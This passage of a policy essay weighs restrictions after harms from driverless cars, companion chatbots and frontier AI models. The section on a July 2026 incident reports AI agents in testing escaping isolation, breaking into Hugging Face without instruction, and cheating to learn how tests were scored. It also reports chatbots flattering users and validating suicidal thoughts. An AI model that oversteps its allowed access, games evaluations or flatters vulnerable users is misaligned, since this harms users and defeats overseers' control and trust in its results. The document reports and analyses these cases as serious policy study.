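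The usual objection to deploying driverless cars early is that a few terrible accidents involving a mediocre system could lead to bans or scare off passengers for years. The lives saved in Kalra and Groves's estimates depend on people continuing to accept the cars. People judge machines' errors harshly, and the nuclear industry's history is a reason to take the risk of a backlash seriously.

Some invented numbers show how the two arguments compare. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If cars 10% safer than human drivers covered 1% of the miles for three years, they would save 120 lives. If later versions were 80% safer and covered half the miles, they would save 16,000 lives a year. If the early launch provoked a backlash that delayed the later versions by a year, 16,000 more people would die, so even a 1% chance of such a backlash means 160 expected deaths, more than the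 120 lives saved. But if the early driving brought the later versions forward by one month, it would save more than 1,300 lives.

The lives saved directly by an early launch therefore matter much less than learning and backlash, which are both hard to predict. Kalra and Groves are probably right that waiting for near-perfect cars is a mistake, because engineers can't learn how the cars handle closed freeway lanes until the cars encounter some. But their argument is weaker for launching a car that is only 10% safer, because a year of supervised testing might teach engineers much of the same with less risk of a scandal.

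The Cruise accident is the closest available test of the backlash argument. It ended Cruise's service, but Waymo kept its permits and went on to drive far more than Cruise ever had. The consequences fell mostly on the company at fault, perhaps because a competitor with a better record was already on the same streets. Waymo no longer has a competitor of similar size in California. If one of its cars had killed a road worker in November, after a fix that had already failed, the state might well have stopped the city service too.

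## Restrictions on chatbots after deaths and data leaks

California's regulators could compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers before deciding what to restrict. There are no comparable statistics for chatbots, so nobody knows how many people have died or survived because of a conversation with one. States and companies have restricted chatbots anyway, mostly because several teenagers died by suicide after long conversations with them. These restrictions could raise or lower total harm, depending largely on what users turn to instead.

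### The deaths and the lawsuits

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters, most of them created by other users. In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after long and intimate conversations on the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects such as a lack of age checks, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

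That case never reached trial, because Garcia and several other families settled and dropped their suits in October 2026. According to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that month. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cites legal and regulatory difficulties among its reasons and plans to wind down the platform if no buyer will keep it running.

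The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking their help. By December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Florida sued the company in June, and eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. No court has ruled on that accusation.

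Lawsuits show the worst conversations, so they can't show how chatbots affect people on average. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but they don't show whether it made them better or worse.

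The known deaths are weak evidence of whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of suicides overall, as a rough calculation shows. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 70,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered their risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 700 deaths a year. That is far more than the number of deaths in all the lawsuits, but too few to be visible in national statistics.

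The cases are more informative about how chatbots fail. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable over long conversations, the kind troubled teenagers seem to have. Like Waymo's trouble with closed lanes, this is a fault in software that every user shares, so a handful of cases is enough reason to demand a repair. It's harder to say whether they are enough reason to take the chatbot away.

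### What each measure restricts

Illinois passed one of the strictest laws on AI therapy in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks like scheduling and record-keeping but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation. The Act exempts self-help material that doesn't purport to offer therapy. A chatbot built by clinicians to treat depression is therefore illegal in Illinois even with a therapist supervising it, while a general chatbot that people use for the same purpose may well be legal.

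California began with a much milder law, SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with a user. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis line. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations (Newsday, 2025). He objected that the bill might unintentionally become a total ban for minors.

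In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported. The law is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and most of its requirements take effect in July 2027. It sets default limits for minors of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). If an operator sees a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Chatbots may not express romantic interest in a child or encourage the child to rely on them for emotional support. They may not try to treat a child's mental health unless federal regulators oversee them as medical devices.

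An operator that bars minors avoids most of these duties. Some companies may decide that this is cheaper than risk assessments, outside audits and lawsuits by parents. The law would then lead to the total ban for minors that Newsom wanted to avoid, at least on those companies' chatbots.

New York followed in October 2026 with a law that, from 1 January 2027, bans 12 categories of chatbot behaviour towards minors, including pretending to be human. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, finds it unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Companies that share this doubt may make their chatbots colder than the law requires.

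By July 2026 a dozen states had passed chatbot safety laws. Congress has been slower. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors nationwide. Another Senate bill, the CHAT Act, would let minors use them with a parent's consent.

Character.AI chose to go further than most of these laws. After the lawsuits, it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and did so within a month. The company said minors made up less than 10% of its about 20 million monthly users, so the change may have affected up to 2 million young people, although many of them had presumably lied about their age.

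These measures have very different effects on what a user can do next:

| Measure | What the user loses | Most likely substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis-referral duty (California) | Nothing, if the conversation can continue | Usually none |
| Time limits (California, from July 2027) | A minor's chats beyond two hours a day with one company | Another company's chatbot |
| Ban on certain behaviour (New York, from January 2027) | Chatbots that act as a minor's friend or partner | A less guarded app, or an adult's account |
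| Ban on AI therapy (Illinois) | Products offered as therapy, at any age | A general-purpose chatbot |
| Closure to minors (Character.AI) | All open-ended chat on one platform | Another companion app |

The last column is mostly inference, because hardly anyone has measured these substitutions.

### Chatbots built for therapy

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can help comes from a trial of Therabot, a generative AI system that researchers at Dartmouth College built and trained for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues recruited 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 people Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and by 2.6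 points without it. The gap was similar four weeks after treatment ended. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

These effects are large by the usual standards for this kind of treatment, but a waiting list is an easy comparison. People who know they are getting a treatment tend to report feeling better, and those still waiting may report feeling worse. The trial also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, so it can't show how Therabot would affect the people the new laws are mainly meant to protect. Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. A commercial product with millions of users probably wouldn't have the same supervision.

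Older chatbots that chose from replies written by people had smaller effects. In a 2017 trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues gave 70 young adults either the chatbot Woebot or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen more in the Woebot group, but anxiety had fallen about equally in both groups. Woebot's makers closed the app in 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting federal requirements for authorisation. SB 1119 lets a chatbot treat minors only if it goes through the federal authorisation process.

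Even a good trial result may no longer apply after a software update. In a trial with 700 women, a scripted chatbot called Tessa modestly reduced worries about weight and body shape. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, then offered Tessa to the public. The company running Tessa later added generative AI, and in 2023 users reported that the chatbot was giving dieting advice, which is dangerous for people with eating disorders. The charity withdrew Tessa within days. It had already decided to close its human helpline, so people seeking help were left without either service.

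### General-purpose chatbots

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their troubles are not using a therapy product. In a survey by McBain and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked generative AI for mental health advice, and over 90% of those thought it had helped. Their opinion is weak evidence that it did, because young people can't easily tell whether advice was good for them. But with 13% of this age group having asked for such advice, millions of people would probably notice a restriction.

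Tests have found serious mistakes in chatbots' replies. Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, presented language models with situations therapists might face, such as a client with delusions. The models responded inappropriately at least a fifth of the time, and sometimes encouraged the delusion, while licensed therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. McBain and colleagues asked three leading chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots generally declined the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous and answered the safest ones, but were inconsistent about those in between.

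The companies have since replaced the models in both tests. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The improvement is large, but failing 9% of hard cases is still a lot when a million people a week might raise the subject.

Flattery is a subtler problem. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California legislators, summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues. They found that AI systems endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a flattering AI, participants were less willing to make up after a quarrel and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted the flattering AI more, so companies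 have a commercial reason to leave the flattery in.

The evidence on dependence is harder to interpret. In a four-week trial in 2025, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, by voice or text. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people and were more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so the trial couldn't rule out that lonely people talk to chatbots more. If heavy use does cause the loneliness, California's time limits are aimed at the right users.

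Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them (3%) volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide or acting on such thoughts. Neither these students nor the families who sued over teenagers' deaths can know what would have happened without the apps.

### What users do instead

For a troubled user, the best substitute for a chatbot would usually be a clinician, but there aren't enough clinicians, and a ban on AI therapy doesn't add any. Jacobson estimates that the United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), one stated aim of the Illinois law was to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. These providers offer a better service than chatbots, unlike the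 group that gained from restricting nuclear power, which sold a more dangerous product. But many users in Illinois can't get an appointment with a therapist or pay for one. No published study has measured whether more people in Illinois saw a therapist after the law passed.

Without a chatbot, other users might talk to a friend or parent. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, she read from a letter by the mother of a 16-year-old who had died. He had told a chatbot about his intentions but not his parents. Supporters of the law take this to mean that the chatbot replaced his parents, but he might otherwise have told nobody. The case for keeping teenagers away from chatbots depends heavily on which of these is more common, and there is little evidence. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person.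 That suggests a chatbot can do some of what a friend does, but it doesn't show who would have called a friend if the chatbot had been unavailable.

Moving to a less guarded chatbot takes little effort. California's two-hour limit applies separately to each company, so a teenager who reaches it can open a rival's app. Some users return to the same chatbot after a ban. OpenAI banned an 18-year-old Canadian's account after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, and eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Afterward, OpenAI discovered that she had opened another account. Technically skilled users could also run a model on their own computer, where no company would see the conversation.

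Removing a chatbot feature can also hurt the people who keep using it. In February 2023 Replika abruptly stopped its characters from engaging in erotic role-play, after Italy's data protection authority acted against the app. De Freitas and colleagues found that users reacted as if they had lost a partner, and that posts expressing distress increased on the app's main online forum. These users were mostly adults, and forum posts are a poor measure of health. Still, minors whom Character.AI cut off in 2025 may have felt something similar. Character.AI phased in its change over about a month, which may have helped.

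Crisis referrals have better evidence than the other measures. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts suggested that they were in crisis. Only 22% said they were very likely to use the suggested crisis services, and one of the most common reasons for not using them was that they "just want to chat". The researchers randomly chose some users to receive a short automated exchange about what was putting them off. This group was 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service, although only 41% of participants answered the follow-up. A referral therefore seems to work better when the conversation continues. If a chatbot gives the number of a crisis line and then refuses to talk, most people may not contact anyone.

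### Italy's block of ChatGPT

The only careful measurement of what people do when a government cuts off a chatbot comes from Italy, where the cutoff had nothing to do with mental health. On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1.2% of paying subscribers. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the bug. On 31 March Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. It cited the leak and also said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy in response.

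Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. To estimate the effect of Italy's block on ChatGPT, they subtracted the change in output elsewhere from the change in Italy over the same days (a difference-in-differences design). Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered.

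Researchers measured evasion of the block on ChatGPT in Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose combined earlier figures closely tracked Italy's. Compared with this mix, Italians searched Google significantly more for ways around the block, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also rose significantly. Guides to evading the block circulated online, and one Italian developer launched PizzaGPT, a site that gave people access to OpenAI's model without a VPN.

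The finding on output has not held up well. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis with daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The 50% fall is therefore not a reliable estimate of the ban's effect on output. The evidence that people evaded the ban is stronger, but it doesn't show what share of users did so. People who search for a VPN may not use one, and a rise in Tor traffic doesn't show how many of Italy's ChatGPT users were behind it.

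The block did little about the leak, which OpenAI had already fixed, and Italians who used PizzaGPT or a free VPN gave their data to another company that regulators knew even less about. But the block did lead OpenAI to address the authority's other complaints. Before restoring the service on 28 April, OpenAI added clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and a question about users' age.

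Programmers with a deadline are unusually able and motivated to get around a block, so a distressed 14-year-old may give up sooner. But the Italian block covered a whole country and people needed special software to evade it, while a teenager shut out of one companion app needs only to download another.

### Why the sign is unknown

The ban formula compares the harm from the chatbot with the harm from whatever replaces it. Both numbers were positive for driverless taxis, and one was known fairly well, but it is unclear whether chatbots or their replacements cause net harm or net benefit.

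Whether closing a chatbot reduces harm depends on how harmful it was and what its users do instead. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company closes its chatbot to 10,000 troubled teenagers. Half of them move to a less guarded chatbot, a tenth talk to a parent or clinician, and the rest go without. Suppose also that, compared with going without, the less guarded chatbot causes 40 extra episodes of serious self-harm a year per 10,000 users, and talking to a person prevents 100. The alternatives then produce 0.5 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 10 extra episodes a year. If the original chatbot was causing 20, the closure prevents 10. If it was causing 5, the closure adds 5, and if it was preventing 10, the closure adds 20. But if a fifth of the teenagers, rather than a tenth, talk to a person, the alternatives produce no extra episodes, and the closure helps whenever the original chatbot was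 doing harm.

Nobody has measured any of these inputs. People who are confident that a ban on teenage use would reduce or increase deaths are mostly relying on a guess about how many teenagers would talk to an adult.

Researchers could learn a good deal about the effects of chatbot laws without waiting many years. State laws take effect on different dates, as flavour restrictions on vaping did, so economists could compare minors' emergency department visits for self-harm in states with and without a law, using 18- to 20-year-olds as a further control group. Data on deaths alone won't be enough, because in a state with 100 teenage suicides a year, the number could vary by up to 20 by chance, which would hide any plausible effect of a chatbot law.

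Market research firms record which apps panels of people open on their phones. These records could also show whether Character.AI's teenage users went to other companion apps, to messaging apps or nowhere in particular after its closure. The company's own data would be better, but could become harder to obtain if the platform is wound down.

Chatbot companies could provide the most useful evidence. They routinely test new versions on a random sample of users, so they could randomise how a chatbot responds to someone in distress and ask consenting users a few weeks later how they are and whom they have talked to. Deaths are too rare for such a trial, but coroners could record whether the person had been confiding in a chatbot, and researchers could compare these records with answers from similar living people.

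Starting in July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to send yearly reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports will include how many times a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service, but not whether the person contacted the service.

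## Restrictions on the most capable models after a major incident

Researchers could learn within a few years how chatbot laws affect teenagers, because the harm happens often enough to count. The worst harm people fear from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a catastrophe that has never happened, so the argument about restricting these models depends heavily on a probability nobody can measure. An incident in July 2026 gave supporters and opponents of restrictions a concrete case to argue about.

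### The July incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. The agents reached a limited set of internal data and service credentials, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Hugging Face revoked the credentials and fixed the weaknesses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored.

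The incident did little damage but had a lot of signal value. It resembles a reactor accident that kills one person inside the plant, which people rightly treat as more informative than a bus crash. OpenAI seems not to have known what its agents had done until Hugging Face described the break-in about a week later, and one of the models was more capable than any the company had released. CNAS also cites tests in which METR found cheating in at least one in six successful attempts at its hardest tasks, and others in which every frontier model examined by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated or tried to.

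One escape could greatly change a reasonable person's view of how reliably companies isolate their models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert gives a 10% chance that isolation fails in one major test in ten, and a 90% chance that it fails in one in a thousand. If companies have run 20 such tests, a single failure is about 14 times as likely at the higher rate, so the expert should now give that rate about a 60% chance. The escape would be much weaker evidence about whether an escaped model could do catastrophic harm.

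### What companies and governments did

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in which the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. When the work resumed, frontier training had no live internet connection, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

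In November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). It is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

These voluntary measures took no product away, so users had no reason to switch to something more dangerous. The main drawback is that a rival might use the time to catch up.

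On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He considers the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No judge has yet ordered anything, so the suit's effect on total harm depends on what remedy, if any, the state wins.

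The main federal measure, *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on securing advanced AI, predates the incident; President Trump signed it on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order gives the Treasury the leading role in securing the deployment of frontier models and is mostly about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. It is poorly suited to the July incident, in which the threat came from a company's own test. CNAS adds that the government has no oversight of models that companies use only internally. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News wrote *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

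### What is still only a proposal

Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). OpenAI had not finished its own technical review, so nobody drafting the bill could have known exactly what had gone wrong. In September, a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asked AI companies to negotiate a joint framework for slowing development, with outside parties checking that each company complied.

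The most detailed plan came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law on frontier companies:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test and audit the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with the access of an employee.
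- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government could block training that it judged too risky.

Much of this had been proposed before the incident, as is often the case after an accident. Amodei had argued in June that governments should regulate AI models much as they regulate aircraft, with compulsory technical testing.

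Congress had enacted none of this by early December. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, opposed a moratorium in September and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Democrats take control of both houses in January, but any bill will still have to survive a presidential veto (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

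### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In October, Sacks had objected to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks expects that threshold to cover ordinary startups eventually because computing keeps getting cheaper. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf supports regulation but doubts that a company that is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public should decide how fast the whole industry moves.

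The suspicion that the plan favours Anthropic is reasonable, given how fossil-fuel companies gained from nuclear accidents, but it applies to some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company about as much as a large one, so they favour Anthropic over a startup. A compulsory wait before a company's best model can help build its successor does the opposite, because it slows the leader most. This also fits with Anthropic adopting only a 14-day wait by itself, since a company that waits 90 days alone falls behind rivals that don't.

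A proposer's motives affect total harm less than where the restricted activity moves. Rules proposed by Anthropic, for example, might reduce harm while enriching Anthropic if they drove customers to it from a careless startup. The same rules could increase harm if customers switched to downloaded models that nobody monitors.

### Moving to open-weight and foreign models

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November. They found that American startups and large companies were adopting the Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the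 coding tool Cursor.

This is good evidence that companies can switch, but it doesn't show that restrictions make them switch. These companies chose Chinese models while they could still buy American ones. Some of the switching after a future restriction would have happened anyway. Only the rest counts against the rule, and nobody has measured how much that is.

The House chairs also warn that removing the models would take years. If so, a brief restriction could have a long effect. Suppose the government suspends a model for three months, and a tenth of its business customers move to a downloaded one and keep it for three years. For every 100 customers, the suspension removes 300 customer-months of use and adds 360 of the alternative, a diversion share of 1.2. Unlike with a cancelled taxi ride, the share can exceed 1 here because companies build the substitute into their systems.

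It is harder to say whether the substitute is more dangerous. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, no company watches for misuse, and nobody can recall the model if it has a serious fault. A weaker model is less useful to an attacker, though, and probably less able to escape human control. Restricting American models is therefore more likely to increase harm from everyday misuse, such as fraud, which doesn't require the best model. But moving users to models a few months behind may well reduce, for those months, the risk of catastrophes that only the strongest models could cause.

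Restrictions can displace developers as well as users. If American companies stop training new models and Chinese ones don't, China may take the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower progress, but gives the danger of leaving AI to authoritarian powers as a reason to keep building it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) accepts that the American lead is short, but thinks the United States should pause at once and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because getting the risk very low would take many years, far more than the lead allows. If the talks failed, Lifland thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. On this view, the risk of displacement is a reason to seek a treaty, and a domestic rule is a way to start the negotiations.

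### Taking tools from defenders

The newest models can find software flaws quickly and cheaply, which helps attackers break in and helps defenders fix the flaws first. The debate over regulating such models began before the July incident. *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), a May opinion article in the Washington Examiner by a Cato Institute analyst, describes officials who wanted to regulate AI like a drug after the release of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The article calls this a "textbook overcorrection".

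One restriction has already shown how hard it is to block a model's offensive uses while keeping its defensive ones. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic's model Fable went offline, and the Trump administration said it could return once the company had closed a gap in its safeguards. *ai 173 ai pauses*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong a week into the outage, argues that Anthropic could not meet this condition. A model that is good at repairing insecure code has to recognise what makes the code insecure, and an attacker can use the same knowledge. If the commentary is right, the choice was to accept some misuse or to take the model's programming ability away from everyone.

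Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, extends the argument to rules milder than a ban. Stout expects security to depend on many organisations running their own defensive AI, and thinks a system of licensed inspectors would slow the spread of these defences. Providers could instead check who is asking for the most sensitive abilities, roughly as banks check their customers.

How much defenders lose depends on timing. Suppose a new model can find a set of serious flaws, defenders need 30 days to repair them, and attackers need 5 days to exploit them. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the public is exposed for 25 days. If defenders get it 30 days early, the public is not exposed. If the government keeps it from everybody for 90 days, the flaws stay in place, and attackers who get a comparable foreign model on day 60 will find them before defenders do. A restriction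 on public access can therefore help or harm defenders, depending on whether vetted defenders are exempt. These numbers are invented because nobody has published real ones. Stout's article and the commentary on Fable offer arguments but no measurements.

### Delaying medical and scientific benefits

A restriction could also postpone cures. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI eventually prevented 10 million of the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year, each week of delay would lead to about 190,000 more deaths. This harm would exceed every other substitution harm in this section and in the cases of nuclear power, air travel and vaping.

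But restricting a model for a week would delay cures by less than a week. A drug that AI designs still has to go through trials in patients, which take years, and scientists could do other useful work during the interruption. A six-month restriction might delay the average cure by a month, or by a day. The forecast of the benefit also comes from Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, sells the technology. Delayed cures are the most speculative harm from a restriction, and potentially the largest.

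### When a small chance of catastrophe decides the matter

People who favour strong restrictions can accept all of these drawbacks and still have a sound case. The ban formula includes the tail, p × L, and if the loss L is large enough, even a tiny probability p outweighs the inconvenience to programmers. Kolt, a legal scholar, calls such disasters "algorithmic black swans". Kolt argues that officials tend to dismiss risks that are improbable or hard to quantify, and wants cost-benefit analysis of AI rules to give more weight to the worst outcomes. On this account, AI companies have little reason to give those outcomes more weight themselves, because they would not bear most of the losses from a disaster.

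Take a rule that restricts the most capable models for six months. Suppose its substitution costs come to 1,000 deaths, from delayed repairs to hospital software, worse medical advice and so on. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill 10 million people. The change in expected deaths is

1,000 − f × p × 10,000,000

where f is the fraction by which the rule cuts the probability of the catastrophe. If the rule raises the probability, f is negative.

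| Probability without the rule | Rule cuts it by 10% | Rule leaves it unchanged | Rule raises it by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 990 more deaths | 1,000 more | 1,005 more |
| 1 in 1,000 | No change | 1,000 more | 1,500 more |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 fewer | 1,000 more | 6,000 more |

If the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, the rule is a mistake whatever its effect on that risk, but at 1 in 100 it is either very good or very bad, depending on whether it lowers or raises the risk. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a rule that cuts the risk by a tenth breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 800,000, and almost no one who worries about extinction thinks the probability is that low.

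The effect of the rule (the table's columns) matters as much as p (the rows), though most public argument is about p. A high p makes the rule's effect more important, because a badly aimed rule then does more harm. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100 should be more alarmed than a sceptic by a rule that sends developers somewhere less careful.

The value of f depends partly on how much activity moves to other models, because those models could also cause a catastrophe. If 60% of the activity moves to models that are equally likely to cause one, the rule cuts the risk by 40%. If those models are twice as likely to cause one, the rule raises the risk by 20%.

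The effect also depends on whether the rule covers the activity that caused the danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, and at least one of the models had no public users. A ban on releasing that model would have left the test just as dangerous. A rule on how companies isolate models during testing would have addressed the failure, and the diversion share would have been close to zero because customers would have lost nothing. In the table, substitution under such a rule causes perhaps 10 deaths or none, so the rule reduces harm at probabilities a hundred times lower. This is the best reason to expect that a strict rule after an incident like July's could lower total harm.

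If the six-month restriction delayed cures by even one week, the medical estimate of 10 million lives saved a year implies about 190,000 extra deaths. That is far more than the 9,000 lives the restriction saves in the most favourable cell of the table, but far fewer than the 8 million expected lives it would save if the catastrophe were extinction. The numbers on both sides are very large and uncertain, and economists have tried to work out what people should be willing to risk.

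### Jones and Bostrom on delay

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In a simple version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. The society uses the AI for T years and then switches it off for good. It chooses T to maximize the chance of surviving multiplied by how good life is for the survivors.

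Suppose that every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, and that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. The quality of life after T years is then 6 + 0.1T. Continuing for one more year adds 0.1 to this but reduces its expected value by 1%, so the society should continue until 0.01 × (6 + 0.1T) = 0.1, which gives T = 40. By then people consume about 55 times as much as at the start, and the cumulative risk that everyone would die has reached one in three.

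Small changes to the assumptions change the answer greatly. If the yearly risk is 2%, the society should never switch the AI on. If the yearly risk is 1% but each doubling of consumption is worth only half as much as the one before, the best choice is to run the AI for about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. This is because people who are already rich gain little from more wealth but could still lose their lives. When Jones assumes that AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises sharply, because people are then weighing the risk of dying from AI against the risk of dying from other causes.

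The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached opposite conclusions about delay depending on which people he counts. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts everyone who might ever live. A delay wastes a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction destroys all of it. Bostrom therefore calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

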